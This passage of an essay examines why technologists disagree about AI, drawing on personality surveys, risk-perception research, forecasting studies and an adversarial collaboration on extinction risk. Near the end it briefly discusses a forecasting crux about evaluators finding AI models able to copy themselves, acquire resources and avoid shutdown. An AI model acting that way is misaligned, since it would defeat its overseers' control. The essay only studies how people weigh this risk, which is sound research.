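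The true link may be stronger, because imprecise questionnaires weaken correlations. Psychologists rate a scale's consistency, or reliability, from 0 to 1. If both scales had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between people's real neuroticism and their real attitude would be −0.172 divided by 0.7, or about −0.25, and neuroticism would account for 6 per cent of the differences in attitude. The true link could also be weaker, because some people like to present themselves as calm, curious, hard-working and modern. That would create a correlation between personality scores and reported attitudes even if the two were really unrelated.

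The five traits together explain more than any one of them. The squares of the five Japanese correlations add up to 26 per cent, but this is almost certainly too high, because the traits overlap and the sum counts some differences twice.

Openness is the personality trait most consistently linked with liking AI, but people who spend their lives on new ideas are likely to be unusually open. If nearly all technologists score high on openness, it can explain little of the disagreement among them.

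### People who work on AI risk

The surveys most relevant to this disagreement cover alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the world's most important problems.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Their company, AE Studio, also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. Both groups scored higher than the comparison sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Sleegers and Moss point out that the comparison sample seems to have come entirely from Brazil. The neuroticism result is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks for the theory that nervous people worry about AI.

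Sleegers and Moss reached the opposite conclusion about neuroticism. They compared about 1,500 effective altruists, surveyed in 2018, with people of the same sex and similar age. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men. Among those aged 21 to 30 the gap was 0.39 standard deviations, so the average effective altruist was less neurotic than about 65 per cent of men his age. The two surveys used different questions and recruited people differently, but Sleegers and Moss's result is more trustworthy because it accounts for age and sex.

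Sleegers and Moss also tested whether personality predicted which causes effective altruists favoured. They took the average priority each person gave to AI risk, pandemics, nuclear security and other existential risks, and subtracted the average for global poverty and mental health. If anxiety made people focus on catastrophe, more neurotic respondents should have scored higher. But after adjusting for age and sex, Sleegers and Moss found no significant link with neuroticism or any other Big Five trait. People who were less inclined to imagine themselves in someone else's place gave existential risks slightly more priority.

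This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of anxiety on which problems effective altruists choose. It is weaker evidence about enthusiasm, since someone might work on AI risk because she longs for what safe AI could do. Sleegers and Moss add that their data may understate the links, because effective altruists may resemble one another in the relevant ways.

More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues agreed to some extent with pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A program using the researchers' scores for personality and moral values predicted their positions on this and other issues significantly better than chance. The most useful score for predicting views on a pause was how much a researcher valued liberty, which is a moral value rather than a tendency to feel anxious or hopeful.

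The survey's most surprising result was that alignment researchers who led or helped to lead an organisation scored unusually high, as a group, on general optimism. This was measured with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Yet their organisations exist because AI might go badly wrong. These leaders were about 18 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed, or some 22 people, recruited through a call on the internet. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that people can be optimistic by temperament and seriously concerned about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a self-described optimist, is another example.

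Berg and colleagues also asked how soon researchers expected AGI and whether the field was on track to make it safe. Their survey therefore contains rough measures of personality, beliefs and enthusiasm from the same people, and anyone can download the data. But their analysis predicted opinions from personality and values without comparing researchers who had the same beliefs, so it doesn't show whether temperament affects enthusiasm directly.

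To find out whether temperament divides technologists, researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to alignment researchers, the engineers who build the most advanced models and the founders who want AGI as soon as possible. Personality studies of the general public can't replace a survey of the engineers and founders. If the founders were as optimistic by temperament as the leaders of alignment organisations, optimism might explain why people start organisations but not which kind they start.

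### Optimists and pessimists as forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether optimists or pessimists make better forecasts. In the mid-1980s he began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to predict events, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He collected roughly 28,000 predictions, according to a later account of his quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Some of the experts were "doomsters", who thought the world was running out of everything, and others were "boomsters", who thought people could find affordable substitutes for whatever ran short.

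Collins explains the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength. Tetlock then scored them on calibration and discrimination. If a well-calibrated expert gives many events a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of them will happen. An expert who discriminates well gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not.

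LeCompte's review of the book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that neither optimists nor pessimists had a general advantage in forecasting, and that moderates did better than people at either extreme. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance that things would improve, and extreme pessimists the chance that they would get worse. An extreme outlook reduced accuracy most among experts who organised their thinking around one big idea, but it slightly helped those who drew on many ideas.

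The errors partly cancelled out because they ran in opposite directions. Collins notes that the average forecast of the experts with one big idea was more accurate than 95 per cent of those experts. A group with both doomsters and boomsters may therefore forecast better than nearly all its members.

Tetlock's results suggest that a general outlook affects specific forecasts, which is one step in the indirect route from temperament to enthusiasm. They do not show that the outlook comes from temperament, since a cheerful person might have become a doomster after reading about scarce resources such as copper.

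Moderates did better on average over thousands of questions, but an extreme view may be right on any one question, so the results don't imply that the truth about AI lies somewhere in the middle. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They expected experts who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile to predict more proliferation and war than experts who thought it was robust. Which group would be more accurate depended on whether deterrence was fragile and on how governments responded.

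### Von Neumann and Wiener

Steve Heims's 1980 double biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener*, used temperament to explain the lives of two mathematicians who helped lay the foundations of computing and automatic control. Von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and continued to work on nuclear weapons after the war. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener turned down any project that might help to kill people and all grants from the US Department of Defense, and this held back his career.

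Heims linked von Neumann's attraction to official power and his ideological rigidity to his desire for the certainty of axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematical proofs. Such a man would be comfortable with a technology that he and his colleagues could calculate and control, and impatient with the messy politics around it.

Von Neumann is a poor example of a carefree enthusiast. The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built* describes him coming home from Los Alamos in the spring of 1945 and telling his wife, Klári, that he and his colleagues were creating a monster that would change history, "provided there is any history left". He became even more agitated when he talked about future computers, and she gave him sleeping pills and a strong drink. Ten years later, he predicted new forms of climate warfare in a *Fortune* article called "Can We Survive Technology?"

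Von Neumann was therefore frightened by the technology but kept building it. He may have accepted more danger than Wiener would, or thought that stopping was even more dangerous. Norman Macrae's biography supports the second possibility. According to Publishers Weekly's *John Von Neumann*, Macrae's view is that von Neumann favoured nuclear deterrence because he foresaw that Stalin would soon have the bomb. If so, he and Wiener differed partly in their beliefs about the Soviet Union, and von Neumann's love of axioms isn't needed to explain the difference.

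Von Neumann's biographers and reviewers disagree about his temperament. IET's *Book review The Man from the Future by Ananyo Bhattacharya* describes an extrovert who greeted guests at his lavish parties with "Call me Johnny". Publishers Weekly's summary of Macrae describes him as shy, self-critical and excessively polite. He could have been both, but a biographer who knows how a life turned out can easily emphasize the traits that fit the outcome. Critics accused Heims of something similar. McCarthy (1980), a founder of AI research, complained that political bias had led Heims to make Wiener the good guy for refusing military work and von Neumann the bad guy for doing it. In an exchange of letters with Peierls, Heims objected that Peierls seemed more interested in defending von Neumann's memory than in the social issues the book had raised.

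Even an unbiased comparison of two people can prove very little. Suppose a biographer compares a scientist who builds weapons with one who refuses, and thinks that love of certainty explains the difference. If the trait has no effect, there is still an even chance that the weapon-builder loves certainty more. A biographer who tries twenty irrelevant traits can expect about ten to fit. But with ten weapon-builders and ten refusers, the chance that the ten highest scorers on an irrelevant trait would all be weapon-builders is about 1 in 185,000.

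The cases of von Neumann and Wiener show that mathematical brilliance and a belief in the power of technology do not determine whether someone will work on weapons. They also suggest hypotheses that researchers could test in larger groups, such as whether people who dislike uncertainty are more willing to trust technical solutions.

### Does anxiety come before the belief?

Anxiety and fear of AI might be correlated because alarming beliefs make people anxious. Someone who concludes that AI has a 25 per cent chance of killing her children will probably sleep worse, and may then describe herself as "anxious, easily upset" on a questionnaire. Von Neumann's agitation in 1945 was due at least partly to the bomb he was helping to build.

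Questions about how people generally feel reduce this problem but cannot remove it, since a worry that lasts for years may change how people describe themselves. In the discussion of his survey, Moss argued that involvement in effective altruism probably has little effect on these answers, because personality is fairly stable and his team's research on members' mental health had not pointed to a large effect. His argument may not hold for someone who has spent five years thinking about extinction. Researchers could test this by measuring computer science students' personalities before they have heard much about AI risk, then asking for their views on AI several years later.

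Selection into professions can also mislead. A reader of Sleegers and Moss's survey compared effective altruists to air-traffic controllers, who may be calmer than average despite their stressful work, because anxious people avoid the job or fail the psychological tests. Grant-funded work on AI risk is insecure and requires a tolerance for failure, so it may put off nervous people who would otherwise be among the most worried about AI.

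Selection can even create a link between temperament and belief that does not exist outside the profession. Suppose that half of 100 students are anxious and half are calm, and that 25 in each half think AI is very dangerous, so anxiety has no connection with the belief. If the students who are anxious, think AI is very dangerous, or both go into AI safety, the field will attract all 50 anxious students, half of whom think AI is very dangerous, and 25 calm ones, all of whom do. In a survey of the field, calm people would be more likely than anxious people to think AI is very dangerous, but only because of how people entered the field.

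Changes of mind in adulthood are a more serious problem for the theory, because a stable trait cannot by itself explain them. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener wrote to the head of American war research in September 1940, while Britain was under air attack, asking to be of use. He proposed ways of designing weapons faster, and containers of liquefied gas that would burst in the air and engulf a large part of the sky. A few years later he refused to do such work. His personality is unlikely to have changed in between, but he had seen what American scientists had built and what their government did with it.

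Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public about AI only in 2023, at 75. He explained that he used to think it would take 30 to 50 years or more for machines to become smarter than people, but no longer thought so. Bengio also became much more worried late in his career.

Temperament might still affect how people respond to such news. Perhaps a more anxious researcher would have become alarmed years before Hinton did, and a calmer one would have dismissed the same evidence. Testing this would require personality scores from before the researchers changed their views, and nobody seems to have collected these for any of the leading figures in the dispute.

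## Why the same danger looks large to some and small to others

Even a calm person fears some technologies more than others. Psychologists study this as risk perception, which means how large or frightening a danger seems to someone. Risk tolerance is different, because it concerns how much danger a person will accept for a given benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, separate the two with a formula:

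willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

The number b measures how heavily a person weighs danger. Suppose Maria scores a technology's benefit at 60 and its risk at 40. If her b is 1, subtracting b times the risk from the benefit gives 20, and she goes ahead. If her b is 2, the result is −20, and she refuses out of caution. Someone with a b of 1 who scores the risk at 80 also gets −20, but refuses because they see more danger. Likewise, a man who skis recklessly and invests timidly may have the same b for both and see less danger in skiing.

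### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why people fear nuclear power more than cars, which kill far more people. In 1978 they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to handguns, on nine scales. These included how new the risk was, how well scientists understood it, whether people took it on voluntarily and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

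Hazards that scored high on one scale tended to score high on certain others, so the team could reduce the nine scales to two, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic and deadly and that people feared at a gut level. Unfamiliarity was high for new, involuntary and poorly understood hazards whose harm comes later.

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared ordinary people's judgements of risk with those of experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it much lower. The experts' judgements closely followed the estimated number of deaths each year. The League members' and students' judgements did not, but the team could predict them almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and from people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous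 years. Almost 40 per cent of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

The experts rated the hazards much as everybody else did on the nine scales, so they too saw nuclear accidents as catastrophic and dreaded. But they didn't count those qualities as part of the risk. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what "risk" should cover, and more information about reactors would not have settled that part.

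AI is new, hard to understand and possibly uncontrollable, so Slovic's findings suggest that the public will fear it more than experts do. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, to assess 71 possible developments over the next ten years. The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did.

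Slovic's findings help less to explain why AI researchers disagree with one another. The experts' method of counting yearly deaths doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the possible deaths have to be multiplied by their probability. For 3,300 deaths with a yearly chance of one in two million, this gives less than two thousandths of a death a year. But someone who believes that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people gets 400 million expected deaths from the same calculation, without feeling any dread. Hinton's alarm could come from this kind of calculation, and so could LeCun's calm, if he puts the probability close to zero.

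Second, the findings mostly explain why people fear some hazards more than others, not why they disagree about a single hazard such as AI. Dread may explain why nearly everyone fears nuclear power more than bicycles without explaining why one engineer fears nuclear power more than another does. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the research with 382 people and an updated list of hazards. They found the same two dimensions in the averages but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who recruited 83 Americans in 2013, had found that people ranked the 30 original hazards in almost the same order as in 1978, and that dread had come to matter more.

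Familiarity with AI evidently did not calm Hinton or Bengio. Brauner and colleagues also cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Familiarity might still calm others who work with AI every day.

### Liking a technology

People who rate a technology's benefits high tend to rate its risks low, although among real technologies great danger should usually go with great benefit, because governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the pattern in people's ratings depended on whether they liked the technology. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people derive both ratings from their overall feeling about a technology. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, "affect" being the psychologists'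 word for a good or bad feeling.

Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In one, they reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feeling, so they asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, they checked whether students who saw more risk also saw less benefit. The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the rest. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the time limit and 0.07 without it. The groups were small, and when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead of each item, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

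The second experiment was more direct. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record but did not mention the benefits of the electricity. The students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and also raised their rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

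*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in whichever rating (risk or benefit) their text did not discuss.

| What the text told readers | Change in the other rating (10-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
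| Benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 (the theory predicts a rise) |

Three of the four predictions held up in a large sample. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling is the cause. The text about nuclear safety explained that federal regulators work at every plant. A reader might reasonably infer that a government would only go to that much trouble for something valuable, and so raise her estimate of the benefits without liking nuclear power any more.

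If the affect heuristic works as Finucane and colleagues think, it could turn a small difference in initial liking into a large difference in enthusiasm. An engineer who enjoys working with AI would expect more good and less harm from it, and each belief would seem to support the other. But the effects in the experiments were modest, about one point out of ten, and the participants had just read a paragraph about a subject they might never have studied.

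### People who expect great risks and great benefits

The affect heuristic predicts that enthusiasts will see little danger and sceptics little benefit, but it does not account for the largest group in Bao's survey of AI scientists, who were ambivalent because they expected both great benefit and great danger.

In a study by Brauner and colleagues, each person rated the risk and benefit of 15 randomly chosen developments, and the team averaged each person's scores. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the AI experts. Perceived risk therefore accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance in perceived benefit among the public and about 9 per cent among experts. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 20 per cent of experts and 14 per cent of the public are above their group's average on both risk and benefit, compared with the 25 per cent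 expected if the two judgements were unrelated.

Experts may rely less on feeling because they have spent years thinking about the subject, much as the Australian students who had more time showed a weaker link than those who were rushed. Or they may think of AI as powerful in general, which would make both cures and weapons more likely. The experts were a small convenience sample. The team recruited them through its contacts and a list of published email addresses, so the figures could easily differ elsewhere, but their direction is consistent with Bao's much larger survey.

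Brauner and colleagues also asked whether each development would be positive or negative overall, and calculated how much weight people gave to risk and benefit. They report that benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average verdict was −4 and the public's was −20. This gap came from how much risk and benefit the two groups perceived, and hardly any of it from how they weighed them. If the experts had kept their own weighting but seen the risks and benefits that the public saw, their verdict would also have been −20.

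The affect heuristic better explains people whose beliefs are all favorable or all unfavorable, and it does not help explain what ambivalent people decide.

### Group values and skill with numbers

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people judge dangers in ways that suit the values of their group. He calls this cultural cognition and places people's values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to shared responsibility. In disputes over environmental and technological risks, people who favour hierarchy and individualism are usually on the opposite side from those who favour equality and shared responsibility.

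Kahan (2017) explains why this might be in each person's interest. One citizen's opinion about climate change or nuclear power has practically no effect on national policy, so being wrong does her no harm that being right would have prevented. But she could suffer a good deal for holding an opinion that offends her friends and colleagues. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being accurate. The same is true of everyone else, though society suffers when its members can't agree on the facts.

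If group loyalty distorts people's reasoning, skill with numbers may not help. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, which includes both mathematical ability and the habit of using it carefully. Then they showed each person a table of results from an invented experiment. For some people it was about a skin cream:

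| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse, since 75 per cent of them got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it. Many people still conclude that the cream works, because they notice that 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped but looked harmful at first glance.

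The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Conservatives did better when the correct answer was that a ban increased crime, and liberals did better when it was that a ban reduced crime. Participants with poor numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Among those with good numeracy, the gap was about 45 points.

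Kahan and colleagues had predicted the wider gap. A person who glances at the table and sees the answer she hopes for has no reason to look further. If she sees an unwelcome answer, she checks it, but only someone good with numbers will find the mistake. Skill with numbers therefore helps people correct errors that go against their side, but they remain as likely as anyone to overlook errors in its favour.

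Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the wider gap. Ballarini and Sloman did not find it while testing a way to reduce bias, although the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 people in Western Europe a similar problem about immigration. These participants also interpreted the numbers in line with their values, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest. The evidence that people read data to suit their side is stronger than the evidence that mathematical skill makes this worse.

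The doubtful part of the theory matters most for technologists. Nearly all of them are numerate, so numeracy cannot explain why some fear AI and others welcome it. It might explain why the disagreement lasts, if each camp uses its skill to find faults in the other's evidence more than in its own. The groups that matter may also be smaller than Kahan's. An employee of an AI safety organisation might lose most of her friends if she decided that the danger was tiny, and so might a founder who supported a pause when his circle wants AI as fast as possible.

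Researchers could test this by giving both camps a table of results for a fictional AI safety method, with the headings swapped for half of each group. If people in both camps made more mistakes when the correct answer was unwelcome, that would be good evidence of cultural cognition.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed that people's confidence in a technology depends on how close they are to making it. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Military officers and officials who were committed to the missiles but did not make the measurements tended to take the figures as established facts. People further away, such as opponents of the missiles or supporters of bombers, doubted the figures. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the committed users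 the certainty trough.

In AI, the engineers who train the most advanced models would be the nearest group. Investors, enthusiastic managers and companies that build products on those models might be in the trough, and people with no stake in the technology would be further out. The theory would then explain why some of the most confident promises come from people who have never trained a model.

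O'Donovan and colleagues mention MacKenzie's theory and conclude that their survey supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment". They write that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain, but they do not compare the certainty of people at different distances from it, as the claim requires. They asked how much people's jobs involved AI, and about 75 per cent answered "mostly" and 20 per cent "somewhat", so they could have checked whether the first group was less certain than the second.

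The comparisons with the public provide little support either. Asked whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 25 per cent of the British public said they didn't know, against 5 per cent of the researchers. In Bao's survey, members of the public were also more often ambiguous than AI scientists were. These figures suggest that the public is less sure, which MacKenzie would also expect of outsiders. They can't show a trough, because neither survey singled out the committed users, who fall between researchers and the public.

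The slogan that distance lends enchantment fits the evidence less well than the trough does. If distance made AI more appealing, the public should be more optimistic than researchers, but O'Donovan and colleagues found the opposite. Doubt doesn't necessarily reduce enthusiasm, either. An engineer who doubts that her model will work as advertised may expect less from it, while one who doubts that anybody can control it may be more frightened than a confident outsider.

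To test MacKenzie's theory properly, researchers could ask model builders, companies that use their models and unconnected people when some milestone will arrive. Each respondent would give a range of dates that they are 90 per cent sure is right. The theory predicts that the companies will give the narrowest ranges. Researchers could also ask whether respondents want the milestone to arrive, to see whether certainty and enthusiasm go together.

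### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, was still new in 2007, when Dietram Scheufele and colleagues published a survey comparing American researchers in the field with the general public. The researchers worried more about pollution and new health problems, while the public worried more about risks such as the loss of jobs and privacy.

This is surprising if expertise simply makes people less afraid. The researchers worried about the effects of tiny particles on lungs and rivers, rather than the self-copying machines Bill Joy had warned about. They knew that little research existed on these effects. MacKenzie's engineers likewise had doubts because they knew what nobody had measured.

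Someone can be more worried about two particular risks and still be more hopeful overall. Brauner and colleagues describe a study by Siegrist and others from the same year, which surveyed 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology. The public saw higher risks than the experts did, and the difference seemed to reflect people's values as well as their knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues report that earlier surveys on new technologies generally found that the public expects higher risks and lower benefits than scientists do.

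Views of AI are similarly mixed. The German public was more inclined than the experts to believe that AI would destroy humanity, but less inclined to believe that it would favour certain groups of people. It therefore seems better to ask about each danger separately, since a general question about optimism would have hidden the scientists' concern about pollution. Experts' worries can also depend on what they study. In nanotechnology, a survey of toxicologists might have produced different answers from a survey of the people who made the particles.

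### The Extropians

People also form their views of danger in groups. The best-known case is the Extropians, a movement that formed around the philosopher Max More and wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and most other human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote to its email list in the 1990s.

Some members of the list helped create the AI safety movement. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found an institute to bring about superintelligent AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be extremely dangerous unless its makers first learned how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public.

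The Extropians also influenced people who want technology to advance faster. In 2004 More proposed the "proactionary principle", which holds that society should take what is lost by restricting a technology as seriously as the risks of allowing it. "Effective accelerationism", a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI to advance as quickly as possible, shares much of this outlook. One of its founders, Guillaume Verdon, called his computer-chip company Extropic. The Extropians' connection to this movement is looser than their connection to AI safety, because it rests more on shared ideas than on the same people.

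The two camps shared a mailing list and read the same science fiction, so neither of these can explain why they came to want opposite things. Yudkowsky changed his mind while keeping many of the same acquaintances, and Hanson knew Yudkowsky's arguments as well as anyone but remained unconvinced.

Peers may have mattered more after the split. Someone slightly worried about AI may join a group of worried people, hear mostly their arguments and become more worried, while someone slightly hopeful may become more hopeful among accelerationists. Two people who began with similar views could end up disagreeing strongly. But the same separation could arise if people simply join groups that already agree with them. Peer influence isn't always a bias, since informed colleagues' opinions are evidence. Some people say such opinions could change their minds about AI.

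### Money and careers

O'Donovan and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical of people with a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing. The stakes at AI companies can be large, because staff often receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and a long pause in AI development would halve their value. Believing that a pause is necessary would mean disagreeing with her employer and favouring a policy that would cost her $1 million.

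People's opinions of AI can be related to where they work for reasons other than owning shares. Those who consider AI a menace may never apply to a company that builds it, and employees who become alarmed may resign. Others join because they are afraid, hoping to make the most advanced systems safer from the inside. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly out of concern about safety. A company's staff could therefore be unusually hopeful or unusually worried before anyone received shares.

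A job can also affect what people say more than what they think. Hinton was already worried about AI's dangers when he left Google in 2023, and he said he left so he could talk about them without having to consider the effect on the company.

The surveys found only small differences in concern between researchers in industry and those in universities, which is evidence against money having a strong effect on beliefs about danger. But most industry researchers don't work for the companies with the most to gain, so money could still strongly affect the beliefs of those building the largest models without changing the averages much.

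Interests may also influence where researchers place the blame. In the London survey, nearly a quarter of the answers about AI's most worrying feature concerned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues observe that such answers treat the technology and its makers as neutral and blame what other people do with it. That view would suit AI researchers, but self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain their answers, because two thirds of them agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought that industry had too much influence over research.

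The theory of financial interest becomes weaker when people use it to explain everything. A company that calls its product safe is trying to sell it, and some critics say the same of a company that calls its product dangerously powerful. If self-interest predicts both statements equally well, neither is evidence that self-interest was the cause.

People on the other side have interests too. AI safety organisations depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and many of their staff would need a new career if it turned out not to be. Scientists who have publicly warned of extinction, or ridiculed the warning, have reputations to protect. LeCun's company stands to gain if today's leading technology disappoints. Dismissing everyone with a stake in the answer would leave very few experts on either side.

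Having a stake in a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. Outsiders can check Hinton's and LeCun's arguments without asking who pays either man.

A speaker's interests matter when outsiders have to take the speaker's word, for example about the behaviour of an unreleased model. Suppose an employee of the developer would call the model safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Someone who began with even odds should be only 53 per cent confident that the model is safe after hearing her say so. Starting from the same even odds, that person should be 82 per cent confident after hearing it from an independent inspector who would call a safe model safe 90 per cent of the time but a dangerous one safe only 20 per cent of the time.

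If the same employee instead says that the model is dangerous, the listener should think it 67 per cent likely that she is right. Her warning deserves more weight than her reassurance because it goes against her interest. A safety campaigner whose income depends on the danger has the opposite incentive, so an admission that a model seems safe should count for more than another warning. By this standard, the 1,171 employees of AI companies who asked in July 2026 for help developing ways to slow AI research are more persuasive than the same number of campaigners would be, unless many of the employees expected a slowdown to hurt rival companies more than their own.

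## Different beliefs about AI and different ways of reasoning

Technologists may differ in enthusiasm simply because they expect different things from AI. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer has good reason to want it soon, unless they also think it will escape control.

If technologists disagree about facts that will become clear with time, such as whether AI will be able to copy itself by 2030, the dispute should shrink as the answers come in. But they may instead weigh the same evidence differently, for example because some trust historical precedent more than theoretical argument. In that case they could watch the same events and still disagree. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind on the main dispute.

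### The tournament and the adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has studied the disagreement most closely. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

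The institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher chances of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological dangers than the other group did. The gap was widest for AI, but part of it may come from differences that have little to do with AI.

Critics suspected that many tournament participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, in which 22 people took part in April and May 2023. A journal version followed in 2025. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned"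 participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, each of whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would probably not count.

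The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Argument seems to have caused little of that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. When the organisers asked everybody for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned participants each summarised the other group's case largely as that group had. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

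The way participants were chosen made them less likely to change their minds. The organisers recruited sceptics whose estimates in the tournament had been below 1 per cent, which left out anyone the tournament had persuaded to worry. The collaboration is therefore good evidence that informed people can go on disagreeing, but weak evidence about how a newcomer would respond to 80 hours of the same arguments.

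### The best crux

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

The best crux concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants predicted whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. There were 11 people on each side, making 121 possible pairs of opponents. For 49 of those pairs, some version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question.

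Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| Estimate | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

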